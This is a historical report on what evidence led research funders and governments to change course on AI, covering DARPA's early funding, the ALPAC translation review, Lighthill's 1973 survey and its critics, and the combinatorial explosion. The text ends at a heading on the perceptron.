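# What evidence has made research funders and governments change course on AI

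## The funders, the field and what counts as a change of course

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines that can do mental tasks such as understanding language, learning, reasoning and solving problems. From the 1960s to the 1990s, the field depended largely on public money. Private companies now pay for most of it, but governments still fund AI research, and since 2023 they have also written rules for the companies that build the most capable systems.

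In this report, a funder or government changes course when someone with a budget or legal power decides to start, stop, expand, cut, redirect or regulate AI work. A change of opinion alone does not count, so a research director who loses faith in a method but renews its grant has not changed course.

Accounts of these decisions usually name a piece of evidence as the cause, such as a damning review, a failed test or a machine that beat a champion. Some of these explanations hold up much better than others. To judge them, it helps to know who controlled the money, how they had been distributing it, and what it takes for evidence to cause a decision.

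### Who paid, and on what terms

The first grant was a small one from a private funder, the Rockefeller Foundation. In 1955 four researchers, including the mathematicians John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, asked the foundation to pay for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Their premise was that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. The foundation's officers had doubts and gave $7,500, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American government support for computing.

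Military funding soon followed. The US Air Force paid for nearly all the work on the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw that proved theorems in logic. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started their AI project in 1957 on a verbal agreement with the director of a military-funded laboratory. McCarthy recalled the terms as "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch" in exchange for supervising some of the laboratory's graduate students.

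The scale of AI funding changed in 1962, when the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA (ARPA in some periods), opened its Information Processing Techniques Office. DARPA supplied most of the American support for AI over the next three decades. In the early years nearly all of that money went to a few "centers of excellence": MIT, the Carnegie Institute of Technology (now Carnegie Mellon University), Stanford University from 1963 and the Stanford Research Institute from 1966. Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI and set few specific objectives for it. The office's first director, J.C.R. Licklider, justified the spending as a route to better military command-and-control systems. But his categories were so broad that for ten to fifteen years the leading researchers could treat their work as having no immediate application.

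DARPA also chose its researchers informally. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that the agency funded well-connected groups without formal competitive review or specific deliverables. Licklider had been on the MIT faculty, sent MIT a great deal of DARPA money, went back to MIT to run Project MAC, and then returned to DARPA for a second term as director. Haigh concedes that this looks too cozy by modern standards, but he calls the agency's early record in computing spectacular, since the internet, computer graphics and time-sharing all owe something to it.

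Because the arrangement set no agreed goals, AI researchers had little they could fail at, but they also had little to show a new director who asked what the money had bought. Haigh adds three more weaknesses: the work was concentrated in a handful of laboratories, it needed very expensive computers, and for decades it produced nothing with obvious commercial value that might have attracted other sponsors.

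In Britain the main funder was the Science Research Council (SRC), which supported university science by judging applications from researchers. According to the University of Edinburgh's *History of AI at Edinburgh*, British AI began in an Edinburgh flat in 1963 with a small group around Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker who was then Reader in Surgical Science. In 1966 a single large SRC grant to Michie, Christopher Longuet-Higgins and Richard Gregory paid for a Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception. The three disagreed about what AI research was for, and Gregory left in 1970, according to the university's *A Short History of the Antecedents of the School of Informatics*.

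The council had no single body to settle such a disagreement, because AI applications concerned both its computing committee, under the Engineering Board, and its biology committee, under the Science Board. By the early 1970s the applications had become so numerous and varied that the SRC's chairman commissioned an outsider, the mathematician James Lighthill, to review the field. Lighthill gives this reason for the commission at the start of his survey, which was published with comments by Sutherland and colleagues in *Lighthill Report* (1973).

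Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) ran joint projects with companies and set targets, unlike funders that gave broad grants with few goals. In December 1966 MITI launched a five-year, 10-billion-yen effort to build a computer that would outperform IBM's System/360 by 1971, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Launch of the large ultra-high-performance computer development project* (2023). Its project closest to AI was a pattern-recognition program, which began in 1971 with about 22 billion yen over ten years and aimed largely to get computers to read Japanese characters. Cusumano's *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (1989) credits the program with useful products, including post-office machines that read addresses.

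Most of MITI's software projects in the same period went badly. One venture, begun in 1966 with a subsidy of 2 billion yen and 200 engineers, was supposed to produce a common programming language for the machines of three manufacturers. It failed completely, and the ministry dissolved it in 1972. MITI kept funding software projects, each designed to fix some fault of the one before. These were not AI projects, but they show that a funder that still wants the goal may respond to a missed target by redesigning the program instead of leaving the field.

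### What the money bought

AI research in these decades had a few main strands. Search was the most general. A search program represented a problem as a network of possible situations, linked by permitted moves, and looked for a path from the start to the goal. Chess programs work this way, as do programs that pack containers. Logic researchers tried to build machines that could prove theorems or draw conclusions from stored facts. Robot builders tried to combine sight, planning and movement in one machine, and the Stanford Research Institute built the best-known example, Shakey. Language researchers worked on translation and on programs that could follow typed English. Speech researchers began with single spoken digits, which Bell Laboratories could recognize in the 1950s, and moved on to continuous sentences. Most of the DARPA laboratories favored symbolic methods, in which programmers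 write the symbols and rules that the machine applies. A rival approach trained networks of simulated neurons on examples. The US Navy supported it early on, and it declined in the 1960s, but today's leading systems descend from it.

### What "AI winter" means

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it both fall sharply. Most accounts list two, one starting in the mid-1970s and the other in the late 1980s. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) says commentators use the term for a time of "decline, pessimism, and low funding".

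Haigh thinks the earlier winter never happened. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, just before the supposed winter, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The association as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

These figures are good evidence of interest in AI but weak evidence of funding, because joining a society is easy and a field can gain members while its largest laboratories lose their grants. Haigh writes that any slowdown at DARPA would have hurt most at the few famous sites whose researchers later gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs. So the winter of the 1970s, if the word applies, was a fall in what particular funders gave to particular places. There is little dispute about the downturn of the late 1980s, and in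 a later column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes the two-decade slump that followed as the real AI winter.

Even that winter did not reach every country at once. Membership of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence rose from its founding in 1986 until 1993. Nishida (2012), in *The Best of AI in Japan*, suggests that Japanese researchers may have relied more on government and large companies with long horizons, but adds that nobody knows the true reason. New societies also tend to grow in their first years whatever the conditions. The word "winter" obscures causes, because it makes a loss of funding sound like a natural event when in each case funders decided to stop paying.

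### How evidence enters a decision

Carol Weiss, an American scholar who spent years studying how the US government used social research, published the classic paper on this subject in 1979. She listed seven meanings of "using research", which AcaWiki summarizes in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*. Later writers usually reduce them to three main kinds, which the William T. Grant Foundation's *Using Research* defines plainly.

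Instrumental use means using findings to settle a specific choice. On April 12, 1955, Thomas Francis announced that a trial involving more than a million American children had shown that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked, and the US government licensed the vaccine the same day. Weiss thought such cases were rare in social policy. They require a well-defined decision, officials with the authority to make it, clear findings that arrive while those officials are still deliberating, and no strong opposing political interest.

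Conceptual use means that research changes how people see a problem without settling what to do about it. In 1966 a survey of some 600,000 American pupils led the sociologist James Coleman to report that differences between schools' resources explained much less of the gap in test scores than family background did. Afterward, officials debating equality in schools focused more on what pupils learned and less on what schools spent. Weiss believed that most research influences policy in this slow way. She also warned that wrong ideas can spread this way as easily as right ones.

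In political use, decision-makers use research to support a position they already hold. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economic growth drops sharply once a country's public debt passes 90% of its yearly output. Politicians in Europe and the United States who already wanted to cut spending often cited the figure. In 2013 three economists at the University of Massachusetts found a spreadsheet error and other faults in the calculation. Correcting them removed most of the drop, but the politicians did not abandon their budgets.

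Weiss was writing about social science, which she thought was seldom authoritative enough to force a decision. Her pessimism may not apply fully to AI, because testing whether a machine can recognize a thousand spoken words gives a clearer result. But someone still has to decide how much that result matters, and her categories apply to that decision.

Weiss's scheme does little to explain timing. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes when three things that usually develop separately come together: a problem that officials feel they must deal with, a proposal that is ready to use, and a favorable political mood. Britain's Clean Air Act of 1956 is an example. Campaigners had proposed smokeless zones since the 1930s, and doctors had long known that coal smoke harmed people. Then the London smog of December 1952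 killed thousands. Members of Parliament pressed a reluctant government, a committee of inquiry endorsed the zones, and the law followed. The evidence about smoke was old, but the political mood and the urgency had changed. Kingdon's model is easier to apply afterward than in advance, since almost any past decision can be made to fit it. It is still useful as a reminder to look for the proposal that already existed and the political mood that allowed it to pass.

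### Four questions to ask of each decision

Four questions help to separate evidence that moved a decision from evidence that merely stood near it:

1. Did the people who decided cite the evidence?
2. Did the evidence come before the decision?
3. Would other causes have been enough without it?
4. Did anyone later reverse the decision, and on what grounds?

Citation is the easiest sign of influence to check, but also the weakest. The budget-cutters of 2010 cited their paper constantly, but that doesn't show it changed their minds. A missing citation is also weak evidence that research had no influence, because conceptual use, in which research changes how people think, often leaves no trace in the documents.

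Timing also rules out some evidence. IBM, whose researchers had helped to launch the field, lost interest in AI toward 1960, and an internal report from about that year argued strongly against broad support for it. The National Research Council mentions the report but does not say whether managers had already lost interest before they read it. If they had, the report recorded their decision rather than causing it.

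The hardest part is usually checking for other causes, because funding decisions rarely have just one. For instance, DARPA turned toward applied work in the 1970s while Congress was pressing the military to stop paying for research without a military use. If another pressure would have produced the same cut anyway, the evidence at most helped to choose the target or made the cut easier to defend.

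Reversals show what a decision rested on. Within weeks of the polio vaccine's licensing, batches from one manufacturer gave children the disease. The government suspended vaccination, tightened its safety tests and started again. Evidence led it to start, stop and resume the program, which makes this one of the clearest cases of instrumental use. Suppose instead that a funder abandons a field because experts call it hopeless, then returns some years later because a foreign competitor has announced a large program, though nobody has answered the experts' objection. Then either the objection never mattered as much as people thought, or the funder now fears something else more.

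### How good the record is

Answering all four questions requires documents from the time, such as minutes, letters and budget papers. The published histories of AI's early decades use few of these. The National Research Council acknowledges that its chapter on AI relies mostly on published accounts, technical literature and interviews with the leaders of research centers, and took little from the funding agencies' own records. It adds that, with some notable exceptions, the other histories of the preceding 25 years have the same weakness. Many of them come from people inside the field. Many familiar claims that a particular report ended particular funding therefore rest on the memories of participants, often those who lost the money, and deserve less confidence than their frequent repetition suggests.

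*What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) has since added to the evidence on the British case, drawing on Lighthill's papers at University College London and Michie's at the British Library. From letters between Lighthill and the SRC's chairman, Agar concluded that the council had given its apparently independent reviewer a preliminary steer. This conclusion bears directly on whether the review came before the decision.

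## Expert reviews: the ALPAC and Lighthill reports

Most histories of AI funding mention two expert reviews. In 1966 an American committee, ALPAC, reported on machine translation, and for about twenty years afterward the US government funded very little work on it. In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published James Lighthill's survey of AI as a whole, and British AI research lost much of its standing and some of its funding.

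The reviewers worked in nearly opposite ways. The American committee worked for more than a year, heard witnesses, collected prices and paid for an experiment. Lighthill spent two months reading, writing letters and talking to people, and then gave his opinion. Comparing the two reviews gives some idea of how much the quality of a review's evidence affects how funders respond to it.

### The committee that priced translation

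By 1963 the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had funded machine translation for about ten years, mainly in the hope of reading Russian science quickly. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and its Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its members included two linguists (one of whom soon resigned), a psychologist and an AI researcher. Two others, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it, according to a review of the ALPAC report by Hutchins (1996), a historian of the field.

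The committee saw two possible reasons for a government to fund such research. The work could be intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission, or it could promise early savings, better performance or a way to meet an operational need. The members decided that the agencies had mostly funded the work for the second reason, so they judged it by its practical value. This meant finding out how much translation the government needed, what it cost, and whether there was a shortage.

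As far as ALPAC could tell, there was no shortage of translators. The federal employment service in Washington had about 500 translators registered for work and no requests for a full-time translator. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that contracted out translation to freelancers, had 4,000 people under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) put total government spending on translation at about $13 million a year. The committee wrote to 45 information offices that had earlier complained of a lack of translators, and 25 replied. Nine confirmed that they had been short, but seven of those blamed a lack of authorized posts, and only one blamed a lack of qualified people. The members were puzzled that anyone would spend heavily to mechanize "a small and already economically depressed industry". They added that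 a scientist could learn to read Russian in his own field in 200 hours or less.

Later writers simplify the ALPAC report's price comparison more often than any other part of it. At the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio, computer translation corrected by human editors cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words. The division's own translators cost $40 and its outside contractors $33, while the Joint Publications Research Service charged $16 per 1,000 English words. Only the comparison with the Joint Publications Research Service supports the common claim that machines cost twice as much as people. The different units exaggerate that gap, since an English translation usually has more words than its Russian original, but the $36 also left out overhead and the cost of equipment.

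Editing accounted for 31% of the $36, and assembling the final pages, with their figures and equations, accounted for 40%. If the program's output had needed no editing, the price would have fallen to roughly $25, still above the Joint Publications Research Service's price. The average document took 109 days to pass through the Air Force system, mostly because it waited in successive queues for editing and production, while the Service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

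### How the committee measured quality

The committee's only outside figures on translation quality came from the American Institutes for Research, a private research organization that had tested how well people understood the same Russian documents in human and machine translation. In physics, readers of raw machine output worked 21% more slowly than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing the machine output by hand reduced the comprehension gap to 13% in physics but only to 23% in the earth sciences.

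The government had no reliable way to grade translations, however, so the committee paid one of its members, the Harvard psychologist John Carroll, to develop one. Carroll started from the idea that clarity and faithfulness to the original are separate qualities of a good translation, since a clear sentence can still be inaccurate.

Carroll took six English versions of a Russian book on cybernetics, three by people and three by computer programs, and drew 144 sentences at random from four passages. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian rated each sentence for intelligibility on a scale from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (reads like ordinary text). Then they saw a careful English translation of the original and rated how much it added to what they had understood. If it added a lot, the version they had first read had lost or distorted the meaning. Another eighteen people, who could read scientific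 Russian, did the same but compared each sentence with the original Russian. Carroll shuffled the sentences and arranged the sets so that nobody rated two versions of the same one. The raters knew that machines had produced some of the translations, but not which. They also timed themselves with stopwatches.

The table gives the students' average intelligibility ratings from *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, an appendix to ALPAC's 1966 report.

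| Version | Average rating (1 to 9) |
|---|---|
| Published human translation | 8.30 |
| Rapid human translation, first translator | 8.21 |
| Rapid human translation, second translator | 7.36 |
| Machine program B, second pass | 5.72 |
| Machine program A | 5.50 |
| Machine program C, first pass | 4.73 |

The fidelity ratings ranked the versions in nearly the same order, as did the reading times. Machine-translated sentences took about twice as long to read and rate as human translations. A rating of 5 on Carroll's scale describes a sentence whose general idea emerges only after considerable study, so a determined reader could use the machine translations of the time but would find them unpleasant to read.

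The averages don't show that the ratings of human and machine translations sometimes overlapped. *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (Carroll, 1966), the longer journal version, gives the example of a Russian sentence meaning that by no means every machine may be called an automaton. One of the human translators wrote "However, far from each machine is called an automatic machine." Program A produced "However, by far not every machine is called automatic machine." The students rated the two almost equally, and the Russian readers gave the program 8 and the human 4. Program C's version, which offered the reader a choice between "automatic" and "slot mach.", got 2.67 from the students.

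The experiment was carefully designed, perhaps better than any other evidence in the early history of AI policy, but it had limits. Raters judged sentences one at a time and out of order, whereas a scientist skimming a paper can use the context and the equations. Many people who received raw output from the installed systems found it good enough when they wanted information quickly. The experiment also measured only how good the programs were in the mid-1960s, not how fast they might improve.

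On that last point the committee relied on a weaker comparison. It printed samples from four current systems beside sentences from a January 1954 demonstration by IBM and Georgetown University, and remarked that the older ones were more readable. Hutchins calls this a major flaw. The 1954 program handled a small set of sentences chosen in advance, while the later systems translated ordinary scientific text, and two of the four were still experimental. He finds a similar bias in how the committee treated the editing of machine output. In a trial with 22 translators, eight found editing harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier and six saw no difference, but the committee's main text quotes at length a single translator who had found editing a waste of time.

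Neither Carroll's measurements nor the figures on supply and price depend on any of this. But the forecast that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" rested partly on the unfair comparison and otherwise on expert opinion, including that of Victor Yngve, who ran the translation project at MIT. Yngve thought that fully automatic translation would come some day, but only after researchers gained basic knowledge that nobody yet had.

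### What happened to the money

ALPAC still recommended supporting computational linguistics (the study of language with the help of computers) as a science, to be judged on scientific merit. It also recommended work on practical aids for human translators. West Germany's military translation agency, for example, used a computer to print a glossary for each document. In the agency's tests, translators without a glossary took 66% longer on average.

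Before publication, the Academy's Committee on Science and Public Policy asked Pierce for a separate statement on computational linguistics, because some members feared that the report "read in isolation" might end support for that field too. Pierce suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year, spread over four or five centers. The Academy printed the exchange at the front of the volume.

The ALPAC report came out in November 1966. In *Machine Translation*, a short history of the field, Hutchins writes that it effectively ended most research funding for the next decade, and that the revival came in the 1980s. In his 1996 review, he adds that the general public and other scientists concluded that machine translation was hopeless, and that for years an interest in it was "something to keep quiet about".

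By his dates, some projects ended before the report and others continued for years after it. The University of Washington and the University of Michigan lost their government-funded projects in 1962, and Harvard lost its project in 1964. Georgetown, whose system the committee criticized by name, had received no funding since 1963. Wayne State University's project continued until 1972 and the University of Texas's until 1975. The Air Force used machine translation throughout, and in 1970 it installed a new system, Systran, whose designer had worked on the Georgetown project.

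Hutchins also corrects ALPAC's spending figure, which did more than any other to make the field look wasteful. ALPAC reported that the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and closely related subjects in ten years. That sum included three conferences, the committee's own costs, linguistic research at the University of Pennsylvania that few people counted as translation work, and large military grants that probably went mostly to computer equipment. Hutchins puts the real total for American research at $12 to $13 million.

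The agencies asked for ALPAC's advice and then largely did what it suggested, so the report plausibly influenced their decisions, although Hutchins cites no budget paper or minute in which an official mentions it. The timing fits only partly, since four well-known projects ended before the committee reported. The report was clearly not the only cause. The sponsors were already worried about slow progress when they set up the committee, and they might have let the remaining grants lapse without it.

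American funding for machine translation returned around 1990, although nobody had shown that ALPAC was wrong about Russian in 1965. Hutchins, who thinks the report did real damage, agrees that the quality of the translations was poor and did not justify the spending. He objects that the committee considered only the needs of American officials and scientists, at a time when trade was making translation matter to many other people. Research continued in Europe and Japan, and Americans eventually noticed. So the evidence supported a narrow decision to stop funding Russian machine translation for practical use, but funders and scientists treated it as evidence against machine translation in general.

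ALPAC's effect on the narrow funding decision was close to the instrumental use that Weiss thought so rare. The report addressed a definite choice, went to the agencies that controlled the money, and answered questions that could be answered by counting. The wider stigma was conceptual use, and it persisted after the facts behind it had changed. Six years later, Lighthill cited the American review as careful and its conclusion as "not shaken by any subsequent developments".

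### How Lighthill came to write his survey

Lighthill was a leading expert on fluid dynamics and held the Lucasian chair of mathematics at Cambridge. He had never worked in AI. In the published survey, he writes that the point was to get an outsider's view, because the SRC already had plenty of specialist advice.

The SRC also had a practical decision to make. Researchers at Edinburgh were pressing it to buy them a DEC-10, the American computer on which most US laboratories ran their AI programs. With a British machine, they would have to rewrite software that already existed in the US. But as a British research council, the SRC had to justify importing a large American computer, and it first had to decide whether AI research deserved one.

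The steer that Agar found in Lighthill's correspondence came from the SRC's chairman, the physicist Brian Flowers, who wrote of "plausible charlatans" when he asked Lighthill to do the review. Lighthill had earlier tried to end British research on nuclear fusion, so Flowers was sharing his suspicions with a reviewer who had a record of recommending that expensive, long-range projects stop.

The SRC also had a more favorable opinion. A long-range panel of its own Computing Science Committee, made up of computer professionals, had looked at the machine side of AI and recommended special encouragement for it. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, himself an AI researcher at Edinburgh, ridiculed the panel's reasoning because it had grouped several unrelated subjects as "machine intelligence" on the ground that none of them required the study of human thought. Still, the SRC was not simply gathering information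 when it commissioned a report from a skeptic, since it already had a favorable one.

Agar traces the survey's argument to a principle that Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays closely tied to practical problems. Lighthill had run the Royal Aircraft Establishment, and this view recurs throughout the survey, which is dated July 1972. Agar does not conclude that Lighthill tailored the survey to what its commissioners wanted.

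### Categories A, B and C

Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term purpose. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people with machines in particular tasks, such as reading printed characters, recognizing speech, assembling products, proving theorems or working out the structure of a chemical compound. Category C used computers to study the central nervous system. Its researchers built models of things such as part of the visual cortex or human memory, and compared them with biological and psychological data.

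Both had clear aims, and Lighthill thought both had made respectable if disappointing progress. He judged category A by the tough standard of ordinary engineering. A British company had built an automatic landing system for aircraft with conventional control methods, and the regulator had certified it after demanding proof of a failure rate below one in ten million. AI's pattern-recognition programs had achieved nothing comparable. The successes he found, such as DENDRAL, a Stanford program that inferred chemical structures from laboratory measurements, worked because their developers had built in detailed knowledge of one subject.

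Category B, which Lighthill called the "bridge", was everything in between. Its typical activity was building robots, a word he used broadly for any device or program that mimicked human abilities without doing a useful job. These included machines that combined a camera with a mechanical hand, programs that stacked imaginary blocks, and programs that played chess. Researchers justified category B by what it would contribute to the other two categories. AI was a single science only if category B made that contribution; otherwise it was two separate subjects with little reason to share a name or a budget.

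Lighthill concluded that this research had not produced the results it promised. Robots needed huge amounts of computer time to tell simple objects apart, and giving them even the hand-eye coordination that an octopus can learn took extremely complicated engineering. After twenty-five years of work, the best chess programs played like a good English county club player, and even that skill came from human knowledge built into the formula they used to score positions. General-purpose problem solvers had always performed disappointingly on real problems. He gave one underlying reason, the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must consider grows very rapidly as its store of knowledge grows.

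Lighthill addressed the strongest counterexample he knew, a program that Terry Winograd of MIT had finished in 1971. It could hold a typed conversation about blocks on a table, carry out instructions and ask about ambiguous ones, and it had revived many researchers' hopes. Lighthill praised it warmly but pointed out that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been just enough to support slow conversation about a tiny world. He thought its lasting value would be to the study of human language, which is category C.

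Lighthill also speculated in the survey that men build robots to make up for being unable to bear children, though he called the idea highly uncertain. The passage did not help the survey's credibility.

Lighthill's survey contains much less evidence than ALPAC's report. It gives few references, no costs and no measurements of its own. Readers have to take his word for the mood in the laboratories ("all disenchanting", he wrote of the robot centers). The published version also omits all his specific comments on British research, which were presumably the most directly useful part for a council deciding on British grants. Lighthill acknowledged most of these limits, calling the survey a highly personal view and saying that it made no costed recommendations.

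Some of Lighthill's judgments did not last. He thought machines that could read handwriting were completely out of reach, but by the late 1990s American banks were using neural networks to read the amounts on handwritten checks. He also reported, and clearly shared, the view, which proved correct, that nobody would build a general system able to learn and manage a large body of knowledge before the end of the century.

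### The replies

The SRC published the survey with four responses, which makes the symposium by Lighthill and colleagues more useful. The respondents did not divide neatly into supporters and opponents.

Stuart Sutherland, a professor of experimental psychology at Sussex, argued that Lighthill had defined category B so that it was bound to be judged a failure. Sutherland said B should stand for "basic" research, which aimed to find out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behavior, whether or not any animal uses them or they save anyone money. Lighthill, he said, had never explained why this was not a proper scientific question. Sutherland added that most of the useful ideas had passed from B to the other two categories. In reply to the sneer about robots, he pointed out that a machine that takes its input from the real world shows its designers which problems they have overlooked.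 For example, nobody had realized how messy an ordinary camera image is until people tried to use one.

Sutherland then damaged the cause he was defending by writing that Britain had little first-class basic AI research, that much of what existed was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories, and that spending a large sum such as £1 million at once would not be worthwhile. These comments could have given officials better reasons for caution than Lighthill's report did. Sutherland wanted young researchers to train in America, a DEC machine of the kind Edinburgh was asking for, and generous support for a few able people.

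Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with Lighthill. Supporters of category B defended it by citing its by-products, such as programming techniques and the discovery that a program cannot finish analyzing grammar before it starts on meaning. Needham pointed out that he had first met the idea about grammar and meaning sixteen years earlier, in work on language by computer, and that it was not new then. He thought that AI covered too varied a set of activities to have a policy about, and that refusing it support would be as disastrous as giving it special access to money.

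Longuet-Higgins accepted most of the criticism of AI as technology but valued AI as a way to test theories of thinking. He argued that such a theory could be stated precisely enough to test only as a computer program, because its faults show as soon as the program runs. He also thought Lighthill had paid too much attention to the brain's hardware and too little to its software. Longuet-Higgins proposed the name "cognitive science" for the sciences that this work would enrich, and historians often credit him with coining it.

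Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh group had the most to lose, attacked the way Lighthill had gathered his evidence. Lighthill's survey names about fifty people whose writings, letters or comments had helped him, including John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and other leading Americans. Michie reported that Lighthill had read the Americans' papers but had not asked for their opinions, although the United States supported at least twenty times as much work as Britain. He also questioned whether Lighthill should have visited Edinburgh without looking at the robot research. In the same year, the Edinburgh group's robot, Freddy, assembled a toy car from a jumbled heap of parts. In his best argument, Michie compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of aerodynamics. No one would describe building wind tunnels as the bridge between aircraft design and the study of birds. Robots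 were also test equipment, he wrote, and the real bridge was a theory of intelligence that did not yet exist.

McCarthy published his own reply in 1974, in a review for the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Like Sutherland, he held that the structure of problem-solving is a subject in its own right, separate from its uses and from how living creatures solve problems. He also pointed out that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, so it could hardly be the discovery that defeated them. But he conceded that too many papers announced that a computer had done something for the first time without explaining what anyone had learned from it.

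In June 1973 Lighthill debated Michie, McCarthy and Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London, in a debate staged for television by the BBC. Lighthill argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage, and the other three defended AI as a science with problems of its own. The debate made the dispute famous, but it could have had little influence on the SRC, which had already had Lighthill's survey for about a year.

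Evidence could have narrowed the central disagreement. Lighthill reported that researchers were disenchanted, and Sutherland replied that a visit to MIT would soon dispel that impression. But nobody surveyed the laboratories, commissioned trials or compared programs on agreed tasks, as ALPAC had done with translations. The replies need to be read with some care because Michie and Sutherland both wanted the SRC to buy the machine, and Michie's own department was at stake.

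### What the Science Research Council did

The SRC's decisions followed Lighthill's categories. It supported advanced automation through its engineering side and computer studies of the brain through its science side, but had no separate program for basic AI. The unit Michie had built at Edinburgh broke up. In 1974 the university put most of its AI researchers into a new department under Bernard Meltzer and gave Michie a small, separate research unit. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex the same year.

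The report did not end AI research in Britain, though popular histories often say it did. Edinburgh still had a department of artificial intelligence, and there were active groups at Sussex and Essex. Edinburgh researchers eventually got to work on a DEC-10, which David Warren and his colleagues used in the late 1970s to write a fast compiler for Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The compiler helped to spread Prolog around the world. Some category B research survived by becoming category A. For example, Robin Popplestone and Pat Ambler, who had worked on Freddy, later developed a language for instructing industrial robots in assembly work, the kind of practical goal Lighthill had recommended.

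An editorial note to the archived symposium describes a massive, almost decade-long loss of confidence in AI among the British academic establishment, including the SRC. Small groups could continue, but nobody could set up a large program.

In a 1982 study of the field's development, the sociologist James Fleck looked beyond Lighthill to the way AI was organized. A few centers and a few senior people controlled the subject's resources and reputation. In Britain they were mainly in Edinburgh, where the senior people had quarreled. Depending so heavily on one place made British AI easy to damage, and the people best placed to defend it against Lighthill could not agree about what it was for. Fleck's account is compatible with Agar's, which explains why the SRC chose Lighthill in particular to examine the field.

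On the four questions, the Lighthill report differs from ALPAC's. Decision-makers almost certainly used it, because the SRC's own arrangements reproduced its categories. It also came before the decisions, but Flowers had voiced his suspicion before the report. Other pressures, including the cost of the American computer, the disputes at Edinburgh and even Sutherland's low opinion of British work, might well have been enough to cause some cut. The report added a way of dividing the field that made it possible to cut the middle while claiming to support the rest. That is mostly political use, with some conceptual use in the lasting influence of the categories. Managers at DARPA also read the report, at a time when they were already under pressure to fund more practical work.

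### The verdict of 1982

The reversal came in September 1982, when the SRC, by then renamed the Science and Engineering Research Council, held a review meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems". The name avoided the words "artificial intelligence". The council accepted the meeting's findings, and the subject became part of the Alvey Programme, the government's response to Japan's plans for a new generation of computers.

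The participants' review called Lighthill's report "right for its day", and Lighthill approved of the Alvey plan. The systems that Britain now wanted to build were programs filled with specialist knowledge of a narrow subject, like DENDRAL, which Lighthill had praised in 1972 as an excellent example of what worked. He could therefore support the Alvey plan without giving up anything he had written about category B. Politeness on both sides may also have played a part, since a council that wants to spend money again has no interest in calling its earlier decision a blunder.

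## Theoretical limits: combinatorial explosion and the perceptron

Lighthill's survey blamed AI's disappointments on the combinatorial explosion, an argument that anyone can check with arithmetic and that did not depend on his impressions of the laboratories. If such an argument is right, more money and faster computers will not make the method work, so a funder has a reason to stop that no progress report could supply. The other famous argument of this kind concerned the perceptron, an early machine that learned from examples. The mathematics was sound in both cases, but it covered less than many people later supposed.

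### How a search explodes

A chess player usually has about 35 legal moves to choose from. A program that examines every sequence of ten moves, five by each side, must check 35^10, or about 2.8 × 10^15, sequences. At a million sequences a second, that takes about 87 years. Searching one move further would take about 3,000 years. A computer a thousand times faster could finish the ten-move search in about a month, but in 87 years it could search not quite two moves further.

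In the symposium by Lighthill and colleagues, Lighthill applied the point beyond chess. He blamed the combinatorial explosion for the failure of programs that proved theorems by pure logic, since it soon cancelled the benefit of a faster computer. He thought it would also block any attempt to extend Winograd's talking program from toy blocks to a wider subject. He accepted that programs could avoid the explosion by using heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look. But he defined these as stored human experience, so he credited the programmer with the intelligence.

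Sutherland answered that AI would be a dull subject if blind search were enough. Researchers were trying, among other things, to find out how to express knowledge so that it shortens a search. He said nobody could yet know whether heuristics would cope with very large stores of knowledge.

McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, objected that researchers used "heuristic" for any device that reduces the explosion. Some of these devices contain no specialist knowledge. For instance, suppose a chess program has found a good move and is checking an alternative. Once it finds a reply that makes the alternative worse than the first move, it can drop the alternative without examining the opponent's other replies. This method, alpha-beta pruning, always gives the same answer as the full search. If the program tries the best moves first, it examines about 105 million sequences instead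 of 2.8 × 10^15, which takes under two minutes instead of 87 years. Pruning delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it, and guessing which moves to try first does take knowledge of chess.

McCarthy thought the real difficulty was representing knowledge of the world in a program, but he was too hopeful about the pace of progress. He had bet £250 that chess programs would be much stronger by 1978, and he lost when David Levy, a Scottish master, beat the best program of that year.

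The combinatorial explosion therefore limited programs that knew little about their subject, but it did not show how much knowledge would be enough. It is hard to find a funder that changed course because of it alone. The SRC cut funding for basic AI, but the explosion cannot explain that choice, because it affects industrial planning and theorem proving as much as robots. Lighthill put planning and theorem proving in a category he wanted the council to support.

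### A machine that learned, and what it could not learn

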